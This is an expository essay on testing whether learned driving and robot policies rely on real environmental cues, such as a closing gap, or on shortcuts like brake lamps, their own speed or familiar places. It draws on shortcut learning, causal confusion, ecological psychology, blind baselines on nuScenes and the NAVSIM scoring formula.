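# Testing whether learned driving and robot systems use real information about their surroundings

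## The question, the terms and why shortcuts arise

Learned driving and robot systems control their movements using a policy, which is a function fitted to data. Its inputs may include camera images, laser range readings, a written instruction and measurements of the machine's own motion. Its output is an action, such as pressing the brake or closing the gripper, or a planned path for the next few seconds. Fitting adjusts the policy until its outputs match the desired ones, but does not constrain which inputs the policy uses. A policy can therefore move the machine correctly while ignoring most of what its sensors show of the present scene.

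Take a car that slows down behind a braking vehicle. Its policy could be responding to any of these:

- The closing gap. The image of the vehicle ahead grows as the distance shrinks.
- The brake lights. Two red lamps came on, and in the training data red lamps went with slowing.
- The car's own falling speed. It had already begun to slow, and a car that is slowing usually goes on slowing.
- The place. The street leads to a junction where every driver in the training data slowed.

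In ordinary traffic all of these call for the same action, so an observer cannot tell from the slowing alone which one the policy used. In less ordinary traffic they can call for different actions. The vehicle ahead may have broken brake lamps, or its driver may rest a foot on the brake pedal without slowing. It may stop on an open stretch where nobody in the recordings ever slowed. A policy that merely continues its own motion will handle the rest of the manoeuvre but will not start it, and the collision is prevented by starting to slow in time.

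The gap and the lamps are both environmental information, meaning structure in the sensor signal that depends on the present surroundings and bears on the right action. A policy that brakes for the lamps alone uses some of this information, though not the most dependable part. The car's own speed usually reaches the policy separately, as part of its ego status, which is the vehicle's speed, acceleration and navigation command (turn left, go straight) supplied as numbers. The place is harder to classify, because the policy needs the camera to recognise the junction but then relies on a fact about old recordings, not about the vehicle ahead.

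A shortcut is a cue or rule that gives the right action on the usual data and fails when its link with the relevant fact breaks. Lamps, speed and place all become shortcuts for a policy that relies on them alone. A robot arm may likewise repeat a reach that succeeded in training because the cup always stood there, instead of reaching to where the cup stands now. When engineers pool robot data from separate collections, the background can also reveal the task.

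### What a score leaves open

Evaluators score policies with open-loop or closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the policy plans from recorded data, so its plan does not change what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the policy acts in a simulator or on a road, and its actions affect what it senses next.

The difference between recorded and closed-loop tests is large for the braking car. In a recording, a human driver has already braked, so the speed given to the policy reflects the driver's response to the hazard. A policy that just continues the current slowing will plan something close to what the driver did. In a closed-loop test, no driver has braked first, so the policy must start braking itself. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) uses simulator tests for a related reason, which is that models that do well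 on recorded datasets do not necessarily drive well. Closed-loop testing removes one way to score well without responding to the hazard, but others remain. If the simulated town has the same junctions in training and testing, for example, a policy can still brake because it recognises the place.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the researchers changed it. At least three rules would have scored equally well on the original pictures: judging by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures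 from the same source could not have shown which rule the network had learned, because all three give the same answers on those pictures.

Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint. The story is an anecdote, which they received as a personal communication. They also cite a medical case that is closer to the example of the car braking by place. A classifier that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and then relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

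They propose withholding credit for a high-level ability wherever a shortcut would explain the performance equally well. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a policy reads the scene, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't establish that the policy can't. They also concede that which rule counts as the "intended" one depends on who is judging. This seems less of a problem for driving than for classifying images, because physics settles much of the question. If the vehicle ahead stops and the car behind doesn't, the gap closes whether or not the brake lights are on.

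### Gibson's idea of specification

The American psychologist James Gibson (1904–1979) built a theory of perception, ecological psychology, on physical relations of this sort. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* (Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso, 2018) explains its starting point with the example of a person in a room full of fog. Light still enters the eye and excites the receptors, but the person sees no surfaces. Once the fog clears, light bounces off the walls and furniture, and each surface reflects it differently according to its orientation, texture and colour. The light reaching the eye now has a pattern, which the laws of optics tie to the layout of the room. When the person walks, the pattern flows outward from one still point, the focus of expansion, which marks where the person is heading.

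In Gibson's school, a pattern specifies a property of the surroundings when the two correspond one to one, and such a pattern is called a specifying variable. The correspondence always depends on conditions, which *On the Ecological Approach to Information and Control for Roboticists* (Ibáñez-Gijón, Díaz and colleagues, 2013) sorts by how widely they hold. Some are universal, such as the laws of optics. Some depend on how the members of a species are built, and others hold only within one task. For example, the focus of expansion marks the coming point of contact only while the direction of travel stays the same, and the optical variable tau gives the time to contact only while the closing speed stays the same.

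Light can also specify affordances, the actions that the surroundings allow a given body to perform. Lobo and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Warren showed tall and short people steps of different heights and asked which ones they could climb. The tall group accepted higher steps, but the limit for both groups was about 0.88 of leg length. Their judgments depended on the step's height relative to the body, just as what matters to a driver at a narrow gap is its width relative to the car.

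Engineers can build a controller directly on such variables. Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues describe two robots, the work of Duchon and colleagues, that avoided obstacles by balancing the visual flow on their left and right. With $w_L$ and $w_R$ for the flow vectors on each side and $k$ for a constant, the difference in force between the two sides of the body was

$$\Delta(F_L - F_R) = k\,\frac{\sum \lVert w_L\rVert - \sum \lVert w_R\rVert}{\sum \lVert w_L\rVert + \sum \lVert w_R\rVert}.$$

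Nearby objects produce stronger flow and fill more of the view, so the robot turns away from them. Both robots wandered through cluttered, badly lit rooms with no map or planned path. We can read what information steers them directly from the equation, without an experiment. A learned policy has a very large number of fitted parameters instead of a one-line equation, so we have to test it to find out what information it uses.

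Brake lamps are a different sort of cue because they are only correlated with deceleration, which is the fact that matters. The correlation depends on wiring and driving habits, and a blown bulb breaks it without changing the deceleration. Brake lamps can still be useful because they light up before the gap has visibly changed, and a good driver uses both the lamps and the gap.

People also rely on cues that merely correlate with what they are judging, particularly while they are learning. In *Transfer of attunement in length perception by dynamic touch*, people judged length by touch, and all but five began by relying on nonspecifying variables with every limb. After feedback on the right hand, everyone had dropped the variable they first used with that hand, but only five had found one that specifies length. *An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty* discusses a study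 in which people judging the relative mass of colliding balls did converge on specifying variables with practice. Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues add that learning changes both which variable a person uses and how strongly they respond to it. A driving policy could likewise track the closing gap correctly and still brake too gently.

Gibson's school also makes the more contested claim that perception needs no inference or internal representation. An evaluator can use the distinction between specifying and correlated cues without relying on that claim.

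### How copying an expert produces shortcuts

The people in the touch study abandoned their first variable after feedback on their errors. A policy that learns from recordings may never get the equivalent. Imitation learning fits a policy to demonstrations by an expert, often a human driver or a person operating a robot. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats the job as prediction. Given the sensor readings $o_t$ at each moment, perhaps with some earlier ones, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that gives the highest total log-probability to the actions $a_t$ that the expert took:

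$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t-1}, \dots).$$

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, show with a traffic light what can go wrong:

1. A car waits at red, the light turns green, and the expert drives off. With 0 for brake and 1 for throttle, the recording is a run of zeros followed by a run of ones.
2. The rule "repeat the last action" predicts this recording correctly except at the switch. At ten decisions a second, with half a minute of waiting and half a minute of driving, that makes one error in about six hundred.
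3. The policy can apply the rule even if nobody tells it the last action, because two successive camera frames show whether the car was moving.
4. Recordings held back for validation contain the same long runs, so the rule scores well there too.
5. With the policy in control, the last action is its own. It brakes because it braked a moment ago, and it never sets off.

The only error occurs at the one moment when the light changes and the action should have changed with it. That error barely affects an average over all moments.

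Wen and colleagues named this the copycat problem and proposed two conditions for it, that the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and that the earlier actions can be inferred from the history of observations. They looked for it in six simulated tasks in which jointed figures walk, hop or reach, rather than in driving. They trained a clone of the expert that saw two successive observations, then trained a separate small network to predict each next action from the previous nine actions alone. In all six tasks, the prediction error was smaller for the clone than for the expert. It was about a third as large for a running figure and an eighth as large for a hopping one. The more predictable the clone was relative to its expert, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it tended to earn.

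Predictability alone would be weak evidence, since a fitted network tends to smooth out variation in what it copies. The individual failures are harder to explain this way. One walking figure fell because its right knee kept repeating its previous movement, and some copies of the running figure never started moving.

The copycat problem is one form of causal confusion, in which a policy trained to imitate an expert relies on something that accompanies the expert's action rather than on its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced causal confusion with an example that later papers still repeat. Two identical policies are trained on images of the windscreen and dashboard, but the dashboard is masked for one of them. The dashboard has a lamp that lights when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the lamp is on during all but the first instant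 of each braking manoeuvre, so the policy that sees it learns to brake when the lamp is on. On the road, the lamp lights only after the policy brakes, so the policy never starts braking. The masked policy drives better, despite having less information, because it has to brake in response to the pedestrian in the road.

The example is illustrative and does not come from a road test, but it shows the causal structure. The lamp is an effect of braking. Switching it on by hand would prove this, because the expert would not react. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the same case with the road hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the lamp.

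De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in several standard control tasks. In the video game Pong, they displayed it on the screen as a small symbol. The clone that saw the symbol predicted held-out expert actions better than the clone that did not, but it played worse.

They also reprint results that Wang and colleagues had obtained on the simulated streets of the video game GTA V:

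| Clone's input | Validation perplexity (lower is better) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

de Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence. The spreads on interventions and collisions are wide enough to overlap, so those columns persuade less than the distance does. Still, every driving measure moves against the validation score, and ordinary overfitting would have made the validation score worse as well.

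A policy can learn this kind of shortcut even without a history. Codevilla and colleagues studied one that received a single image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. They included speed because a policy cannot otherwise learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. But in the training data, a stationary car is almost always still stationary a moment later. The policy learns to associate low speed with no acceleration, so it stops too often and has trouble starting again. They called this the inertia problem and observed it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. To counter it, they also trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the car's speed, which encourages it to detect visual signs of the proper speed, such as free space, curves and the state of traffic lights.

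All this work dates from 2019 and 2020, but researchers have continued to raise the problem. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) names the car's own past states among the inputs that can lead to causal confusion. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls the problem persistent and lists attempted remedies, including randomly withholding the car's past motion during training. Both remarks come from reviews of earlier literature. They are evidence that researchers remain concerned, but they do not show how often current systems fail in this way.

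### When the expert saw something the learner cannot

In every case so far, the input contained the true cause, but sometimes the cause is missing. For example, a human driver brakes at the sound of a horn, but the car trained on the recording has no microphone. The fitting procedure can then only link the braking to whatever else is in the data.

Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) study this mismatch, known as the imitation gap, in *IGDrivSim*. The gap exists whenever the expert and the learner observe the world differently. It does harm when behaviour that suited what the expert could see does not suit what the learner can see. Suppose a car in fog imitates drivers recorded in clear weather. It should slow down and react late and sharply, but no demonstration shows that behaviour because the experts never needed it.

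Their clearest evidence comes from a maze of 13 by 13 cells. The expert always knows where the goal is and heads for it, while the learner sees only a small patch around itself and would have to explore to find the goal. A learner cloned from this expert never learns to explore and its returns stay low, but one cloned from an expert with the same narrow view soon reaches the maximum return. The learner sees the same amount in both cases, so the low returns come from the mismatch between what the expert and the learner can see.

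The driving experiments are less clear-cut. Grislain and colleagues used a simulator built on recorded human driving, in which the policy receives the positions of road lines and vehicles instead of camera images. They trained clones with a full view and with several degraded views, then trained further versions with a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. For clones that could see only within a four-metre radius, the penalty cut the share of scenarios in which the car left the road from 7.2 to 4.3 per cent. With a full view, the drop was smaller, from 7.8 to 6.7 per cent. This fits the idea that the penalty teaches caution that the human drivers had no need to show. But a penalty for crashing might improve any clone, even one that saw as much as the human drivers. And with the four-metre view, the share of scenarios with a collision stayed at about 24 per cent with or without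 the penalty.

### Two questions to keep apart

In those results, the clone with a full view, trained without the penalty, collided in 22.2 per cent of scenarios. The clone that could see only four metres, less than a car's length, collided in 24.3 per cent and left the road slightly less often. Losing nearly the whole scene made very little difference on these measures. The full-view clone may have made poor use of what it could see, or the scenarios, about nine seconds long, may seldom have required a longer view. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the scores alone.

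Testing whether a benchmark requires environmental information is different from testing whether a given trained policy uses it. To test the benchmark, an evaluator measures how well a policy can score without that information, usually with a blind baseline, which is a policy denied some or all sensor input. The evaluator tests a given policy by changing the scene and checking whether its action changes as it should.

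The answers can differ in either direction. If a blind policy could pass a benchmark, a good score on it is no evidence that a policy uses information about the road, even if it does. If no blind policy can pass, a policy that passes must have used something from its sensors, but that could be the gap, the lamps or the look of the junction.

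## Criteria for genuine use of environmental information

To find out whether a policy brakes for the gap, the lamps or the junction, an evaluator first has to write a claim that a test could refute. "The car understands traffic" is too vague for that. A testable claim has four parts, given here for the braking car:

- E, the environmental fact: how fast the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing.
- S, the rival cues that usually accompany E and could produce the same action: the brake lamps, the car's own speed and the place.
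- A, the action that should depend on E: how hard the car brakes in the next second.
- C, the conditions in which the claim should hold: dry roads, daylight, speeds of 5 to 20 metres per second, and a clear view of the vehicle ahead.

The list of rival cues is the weak point, because a test rules out only the rivals that somebody thought of.

Software testers already write similar criteria in metamorphic testing. They state how a system's output should change between two related inputs, so they don't need to know the correct output for either. *AutoMT* (2025) uses a language model to turn traffic rules into tests of the form "given, when, then". For example, given that the vehicle approaches an intersection, when the tester adds a red light at the roadside, then the vehicle should slow down. This test covers the conditions, the change in E and the action, but not S, so a policy that slows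 for any new red patch would pass.

### The definition

A policy uses E, as opposed to S, if changing E changes the distribution of its actions while S stays fixed. In symbols, there must be two values $e_1$ and $e_2$ and a setting $s$, all possible under C, for which

$$P(A \mid do(E=e_1),\, do(S=s)) \neq P(A \mid do(E=e_2),\, do(S=s)).$$

The definition compares distributions because some policies choose among several plans at random. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's symbol *do* means that somebody set the variable from outside rather than observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the difference with a barometer. Low air pressure moves the dial and also brings the storm, so a storm is more likely when the reading is low, but moving the dial by hand has no effect on the weather.

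A correlation between E and the action does not show that a policy uses E. Suppose E is the gap to the car ahead. When that car brakes, its brake lamps light and the gap starts to close, so a policy that responds only to the lamps will also brake when the gap closes. An evaluator can discover that the gap has no effect only by changing it while leaving the lamps unchanged.

The change must also affect the action only through E. The encyclopedia describes two ways an experiment can fail this requirement. An experimenter might watch the air pressure and set the dial to match, so that the dial still correlates with the storm. Or an ineffective drug might seem to work because receiving treatment helps patients. Evaluators of driving policies can make both mistakes. If they insert stopped vehicles only at junctions, the location changes along with E. If they paste a vehicle into an image and leave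 a blurred outline, the policy may brake in response to the blur.

Some rival cues are hard to hold fixed. For example, the car's own speed falls as soon as the policy brakes, so the evaluator has to compare the first moments of the response or override the speed input. Other features cannot be separated from E. The image of a vehicle must grow as the gap closes, so its growth is part of the information about E and does not belong in S.

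Even a policy that accelerated towards stopped vehicles would satisfy the definition, because its action depends on E. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into real driving scenes, reports this limit in one of its measures. The measure shows how much the planned path changes, but a large change can still be unsafe or go the wrong way, so the benchmark scores intrusion into the hazard area and clearance separately. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports a related difficulty for methods that try to remove spurious influences. Suppressing the road users that most changed the plan also suppressed some that the policy was right to react to.

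### Six criteria

A claim of genuine use therefore needs more than dependence. Each of these criteria excludes a kind of policy that could pass some of the others:

1. Dependence on E. The action changes when E changes and S does not. A policy that holds its current speed whatever happens fails.
2. Response in the right direction. A hazard ahead should lead to more braking, or to a path around it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), which removed pedestrians from recorded street scenes, shows a failure by a policy called DiffusionDriveV2. It planned to travel further with the pedestrian in view than with the pedestrian removed.
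3. Response that grows with the hazard. A policy fails if it gives the same light touch of the brakes for a vehicle that has slowed slightly and for one that has stopped. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, the rank correlation between the extra clearance that policies gave a pedestrian and the braking that the scene demanded was between −0.37 and 0.07.
4. No response to irrelevant changes. A policy that brakes for any unfamiliar patch in the image fails. It could satisfy the three criteria above, because a pedestrian is also an unfamiliar patch, and a nearer one is larger.
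5. Following E when E and S conflict. A policy that relies on brake lamps fails when the lamps ahead are broken.
6. Persistence in new places and in closed loop. A policy that remembers where drivers braked fails in a new town. One that repeats its own last action, the copycat problem, fails once it has control.

An evaluator has to justify treating a change as irrelevant. *Beyond the Leaderboard* treated making the scene look like night as its irrelevant change, and the pedestrian affected the plan more than this edit did in only 4 to 23 per cent of scenes. But *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes a rule that a vehicle should slow down when day turns to night. Darkness shortens the distance a driver can see, so a policy may be right to respond to it. Repainting a parked car would be a better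 control. The same paper also requires steering to stay unchanged when the size of an obstacle changes, which seems wrong if the car has to steer around it. The evaluator should settle such questions in the written claim before seeing any results.

Testing in new places does not replace testing with conflicting cues. A policy that relies on brake lamps might go undetected in a hundred new towns, because brake lamps are red in all of them, but a single vehicle with blown bulbs could expose it. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* makes the general point that training methods that look for predictors that are stable across environments fail when a misleading cue is equally stable in all of them.

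### When the information is missing

All six criteria assume that the sensors can detect E. Fog, glare or a parked lorry may prevent this, and the policy should then choose an action that would be acceptable for every value of E that is still possible. On most roads this means driving slowly enough to stop within the visible distance. On a motorway, stopping abruptly would not be cautious because of the traffic behind.

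Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues describe a robot that steered by balancing visual flow, but stopped and turned whenever the scene was too dark or too bright for it to detect any flow. Its steering equation could not have handled that case, because with no flow on either side it divides zero by zero. A controller that treated this as "no difference between left and right" would have driven straight on.

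To test for caution, the evaluator compares a blocked view with a clear view of an empty road. The policy should go more slowly when the view is blocked. A policy that drives slowly in both cases may be safe, but it shows no sign of responding to the missing information.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 30 metres behind another vehicle. The vehicle ahead holds a constant speed that is either the same as the car's, 5 metres per second slower, or 10 metres per second slower. If the car brakes at a rate $a$ to remove a closing speed $v$, the gap shrinks by $v^2/2a$, which must be less than the initial gap $d$ to avoid a collision. The car therefore has to brake at more than $v^2/2d$, which is about 0.4 m/s² when the difference is 5 metres per second and 1.7 m/s² when it is 10.

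The evaluator tests four policies. One holds a constant speed, one always slows to a very low speed, one responds to brake lamps, and one responds to the closing distance. The table gives their average braking over the first second, in m/s², before the car's own speed has changed much.

| Scene | Constant speed | Always slow | Brake lamps | Closing distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed, lamps off | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
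| Closing at 5 m/s, lamps on | 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Closing at 10 m/s, lamps on | 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Closing at 10 m/s, lamps off | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Same speed, lamps on | 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Same speed, lamps off, red shop sign added | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Closing at 10 m/s, lamps on, unfamiliar town | 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Dense fog, nothing visible ahead | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 |

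The top three rows are ordinary traffic, in which the lamps agree with the gap. In these rows, every policy except the constant-speed one brakes hard enough to avoid a collision, so avoiding collisions does not identify the right policy. Correlation does not identify it either, because the correlation between closing speed and braking is 0.97 for the closing-distance policy and 0.87 for the lamp follower.

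Holding the lamps fixed separates these two. With the lamps on, the lamp follower brakes at 2.5 whether the closing speed is 0, 5 or 10. With the lamps off, it doesn't brake at all, and at a closing speed of 10 it hits the vehicle ahead after three seconds. Its braking doesn't depend on the gap, so it can't change in the right direction as the gap changes or grow with the hazard. It also reacts to the shop sign. It does brake in the unfamiliar town, so an evaluator who tested only there would have approved it.

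The closing-distance policy brakes at 0.2, 0.6 and 2.2 as the closing speed rises with the lamps on, and at 0 and 2.1 as it rises with the lamps off. Its braking therefore depends on the closing speed, changes in the right direction and increases with the hazard. It brakes slightly for the lamps alone, which is a reasonable use of an early warning, but responds to the gap when the two cues conflict. It also ignores the shop sign and brakes hard enough in the unfamiliar town.

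The constant-speed and always-slow policies each do the same thing in every row. They pass the criterion for irrelevant changes only because nothing affects them, and they fail the other criteria for the same reason. The always-slow policy is still safe in every scene with a visible vehicle, so a count of collisions would rank it equal to the closing-distance policy.

In fog, the constant-speed policy and the lamp follower drive as they would on an empty road. The always-slow policy brakes, but no more than it does in clear air. Only the closing-distance policy brakes in response to the poor visibility.

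The table covers only one second, so the evaluator must also let the policies keep driving in closed loop. As the car slows, the gap closes less quickly, and the closing-distance policy should ease off the brake until the two cars' speeds match. The lamp follower keeps braking as long as the lamps ahead stay lit, even after its car is slower than the one ahead.

Real policies are less tidy than these four. They mix several cues and their outputs vary, so each row would need many scenes.

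### Whether the cue must be a specifying variable

The closing-distance policy responds to the growth of the image of the vehicle ahead. This growth is a specifying variable, meaning that physical law ties it to a fact about the surroundings. A strict evaluator would require any policy to respond to a variable of this kind, because it stays reliable even on roads that nobody has recorded, while a cue that only correlates with the fact may not.

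A more permissive evaluator would accept any cue that is reliable where the system operates. The car's own speed, a map and experience of a junction are all legitimate inputs. A driver who slows because she knows there is a school round the bend drives better than one who waits to see it. Some facts may also have no specifying variable. For example, the light from a parked car may contain nothing that reveals that its driver is about to open the door.

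Ecological psychologists have had much the same argument about people. Segundo-Ortin, Heras-Escribano and Raja (2019), in *Ecological psychology is radical enough*, defend the strict view that specificity is a lawful and unique relation between environment, information and perception. They follow Turvey, Shaw and colleagues, who argued in 1981 that ecological laws relate organisms to the affordances around them. Rob Withagen and Anthony Chemero objected that this view is too strict. According to the summary of their case in *a way forward on specification* (2012), evolution makes it likely that people differ in the information they use for the same task, and much of that information does not specify the property they are judging. They cite studies of touch and of colliding objects in which these differences persisted after fairly extensive practice.

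The same article traces the insistence on specification to the school's claim that perception needs no inference, a claim the evaluator can set aside. But the finding about people doesn't show that the permissive side is right either, because people also crash.

The psychologists David Jacobs and Claire Michaels offer a way to treat the question as one of degree. They place the variables that a person might use in a continuous space, where each supports performance to a different extent. Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues describe a study that did this for people balancing a pole on a movable cart. The researchers modelled the force on the cart as

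$$F(t) = k\,\theta^{(\alpha)}(t-d),$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle from the vertical, $d$ is the person's reaction delay and $k$ is the strength of the response. The number $\alpha$ identifies the variable in use. At 0 it is the angle, at 1 it is the angle's rate of change, and fractional values give variables in between. With practice, people's values of $\alpha$ and $k$ moved into a narrower range, towards combinations that kept the pole steadier in simulations. An evaluator could likewise ask how well a policy's chosen variable supports the task, instead of only whether it specifies E.

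The two sides are also fairly close, because even specifying variables are reliable only under certain conditions. If the vehicle ahead starts to brake harder, for example, less time remains than tau indicates. So the strict evaluator, like the permissive one, has to show that the relevant conditions hold on the roads in question.

A newer dispute is about what makes information reliable. On the "usage-based" account, a pattern specifies something only through its use in an activity. Critics object that a torch that vibrates more strongly near an object gives information about distance whether or not anybody is using it. *Usage, Coordination, and the Modality of Ecological Information*, a 2026 conference abstract, defends the usage-based account by arguing that calling a pattern usable already implies it would keep working across a range of similar circumstances, and that a history of successful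 use can support that expectation. Both sides therefore want information to hold in situations that have not yet occurred. To justify expecting this of a driving system, a developer might appeal to a history of use, such as millions of kilometres of safe driving, or to the laws of optics.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik supplied a measure that suits the permissive side. He held that cues are linked to objects only with some probability, and he used the term "ecological validity" for the correlation between a cue and the fact it indicates. That term now often refers to the realism of an experiment, so "cue validity" is clearer here. *Brunswik's original lens model* (Wolf, 2005) collects his statements on the subject. Brunswik wanted the correlation to come from a representative sample, including cases in which the cue misleads. He also expected a well-adjusted perceiver to have several cues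 that can substitute for one another, and to rely most on the most valid ones.

Measuring a cue's validity, which is a property of the environment, requires a different sample from measuring how much a policy relies on that cue. To measure validity, researchers should draw situations at random from the natural environment, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. But in a random sample of traffic, the lamps and the gap nearly always agree, so the sample reveals little about which one the policy follows. To find that out, the evaluator has to stage the rare situations in which the two conflict. Followers of Brunswik distrust such artificial scenes, and they would be right to object if someone reported the failures in them as an accident rate. The scenes can still show which cue the policy follows.

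High validity can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the lamps light on 998 of every 1,000 occasions when the vehicle ahead slows. The cue is excellent on average, but both exceptions could be vehicles that stop on a fast road with their lamps unlit.

The strict evaluator must therefore show that the sensors can detect the specifying variable early enough, that the conditions it depends on hold, and that the policy responds to it. Physics guarantees the link between the gap and the image, but the policy may still fail to brake in response to the image. The permissive evaluator must show that a representative sample from the intended roads supports the cue's validity, that its failures are not concentrated where they do the most harm, that the policy uses other cues when it fails, and that somebody will notice if its validity drops, as it does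 when a map goes out of date.

The lamp follower might meet the permissive standard on a closed industrial site where staff check every vehicle's lamps each morning and keep people off the roadway. It cannot meet that standard on public roads, because pedestrians and fallen loads have no brake lamps.

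## Removing the sensors: how much of the score remains

Before changing anything in a scene, an evaluator should find out how well a policy could score without seeing it, by training a blind baseline and comparing its score with the full system's. This tests the benchmark and takes fairly little work, since it needs no edited images or new scenarios. But a single blind baseline doesn't show which missing information lowered the score. If a policy scores 20 points less without cameras, the drop may come from lacking information about other cars, or only about where the road goes. Evaluators can separate these by running several baselines, each with slightly more information than the one before.

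### A ladder of baselines

1. Constant velocity. The car keeps its present speed and heading. The score shows how much of the benchmark calls for no decision at all.
2. Ego status only. A small network learns to plan from the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command. Its gain over constant velocity shows how far the car's own motion and the route instruction predict a good path.
3. The full architecture without cameras. The full system's planner gets the same information as the small network, so any gain comes from better design and training.
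4. Ego status plus a map. The gain comes from knowing the road layout.
5. Ego status plus memories of the place. The policy also gets what cameras recorded at the same spot on other drives. This adds lasting facts that a map leaves out, such as how crowded a street usually is.
6. The full system. Only this policy sees the present traffic, signals and weather.

Robot-arm researchers use similar baselines, including policies trained without instructions. In driving, the difference in score between using only memories and using the full system comes closest to measuring what the present scene contributes. This measure is inexact because cameras also show the road edge more precisely than a memory recorded several metres away.

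Training a policy without cameras is a better test of how well a blind policy could do than feeding black images to a finished one. The finished policy was not trained on black images, so it may plan badly because the input is unfamiliar, even on a benchmark that another policy could pass blind. A policy trained without cameras has had the chance to learn the best rule that its remaining inputs allow. Its score is still only a lower bound on what blind policies can achieve, so one poor result doesn't prove that the benchmark requires sight.

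If replacing a policy's images with black ones hardly changes its plans, the policy was making little use of the images. Much worse plans are less informative, because the policy may have been using the images, or the black ones may simply have disrupted its planning.

### Blind policies on nuScenes

Driving researchers began to take blind baselines seriously because of nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. They scored planners on it open-loop by L2 error, the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took over the next three seconds, and by collision rate, which is how often the planned path overlaps another road user.

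In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a small network, AD-MLP, without camera or laser data. Its only inputs were 21 numbers giving the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and the command. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading camera-based policy. VAD had fewer collisions, 0.14 per cent against 0.19, but the difference was only two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The collision measure was also crude, because it counted about 2 per cent of the human drivers' own paths as collisions.

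With only the past path as input, AD-MLP's error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration cut it to 0.49, then velocity to 0.35 and the driving command to 0.29. The command partly revealed the path the model had to predict, since it was "turn left" whenever the recorded car moved more than two metres to the left in the following three seconds. Zhai and colleagues called AD-MLP an impractical toy that could not drive on a real road.

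Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected to using the past positions, because a human driver had produced them. Their version, Ego-MLP, leaves them out and still had an average error of 0.35 metres. They found that 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually good enough. They also measured how often planned paths crossed the edge of the road. The rate was 2.9 per cent for Ego-MLP, compared with 2.5 per cent for VAD and 1.6 per cent for UniAD, which both use cameras. So the cameras did help with something, but the benefit barely showed up in the usual measures.

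They also fed blank images to VAD. It could no longer detect anything, yet its plans stayed largely the same. When they changed the speed it received, the plans changed a great deal. Since VAD had not trained on blank images, how little they affected its plans is good evidence that it made little use of its cameras on these scenes.

### How NAVSIM and Bench2Drive compute their scores

Two benchmarks from 2024 tried to fix this. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) kept real recordings but discarded the easy scenes. On the unfiltered data, holding a constant velocity scored 79 out of 100, compared with 91 for the human drivers. The researchers removed every scene in which constant velocity scored above 80 or the human scored below 80. On the remaining scenes, constant velocity scored 22 and the humans scored 95.

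They also stopped comparing plans with the human's path. A policy sees the sensor data once and plans four seconds of driving. A simulator then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Each scene's score is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. EP is the car's progress relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 1 if the car never comes too close in time to a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

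These weights favor cautious driving. A car that starts at rest and never moves makes no progress, but it can still score 7/12 of the total, or about 58 points, for safety and comfort. A car that makes half the possible progress can score 79.

The small ego-status network scored 65.6, while every policy with sensors scored above 83. Dauner and colleagues concluded that ego status was no longer enough to compete. They also removed speed and acceleration from the inputs to TransFuser, a policy that uses cameras and laser readings, and its score fell by only about two points.

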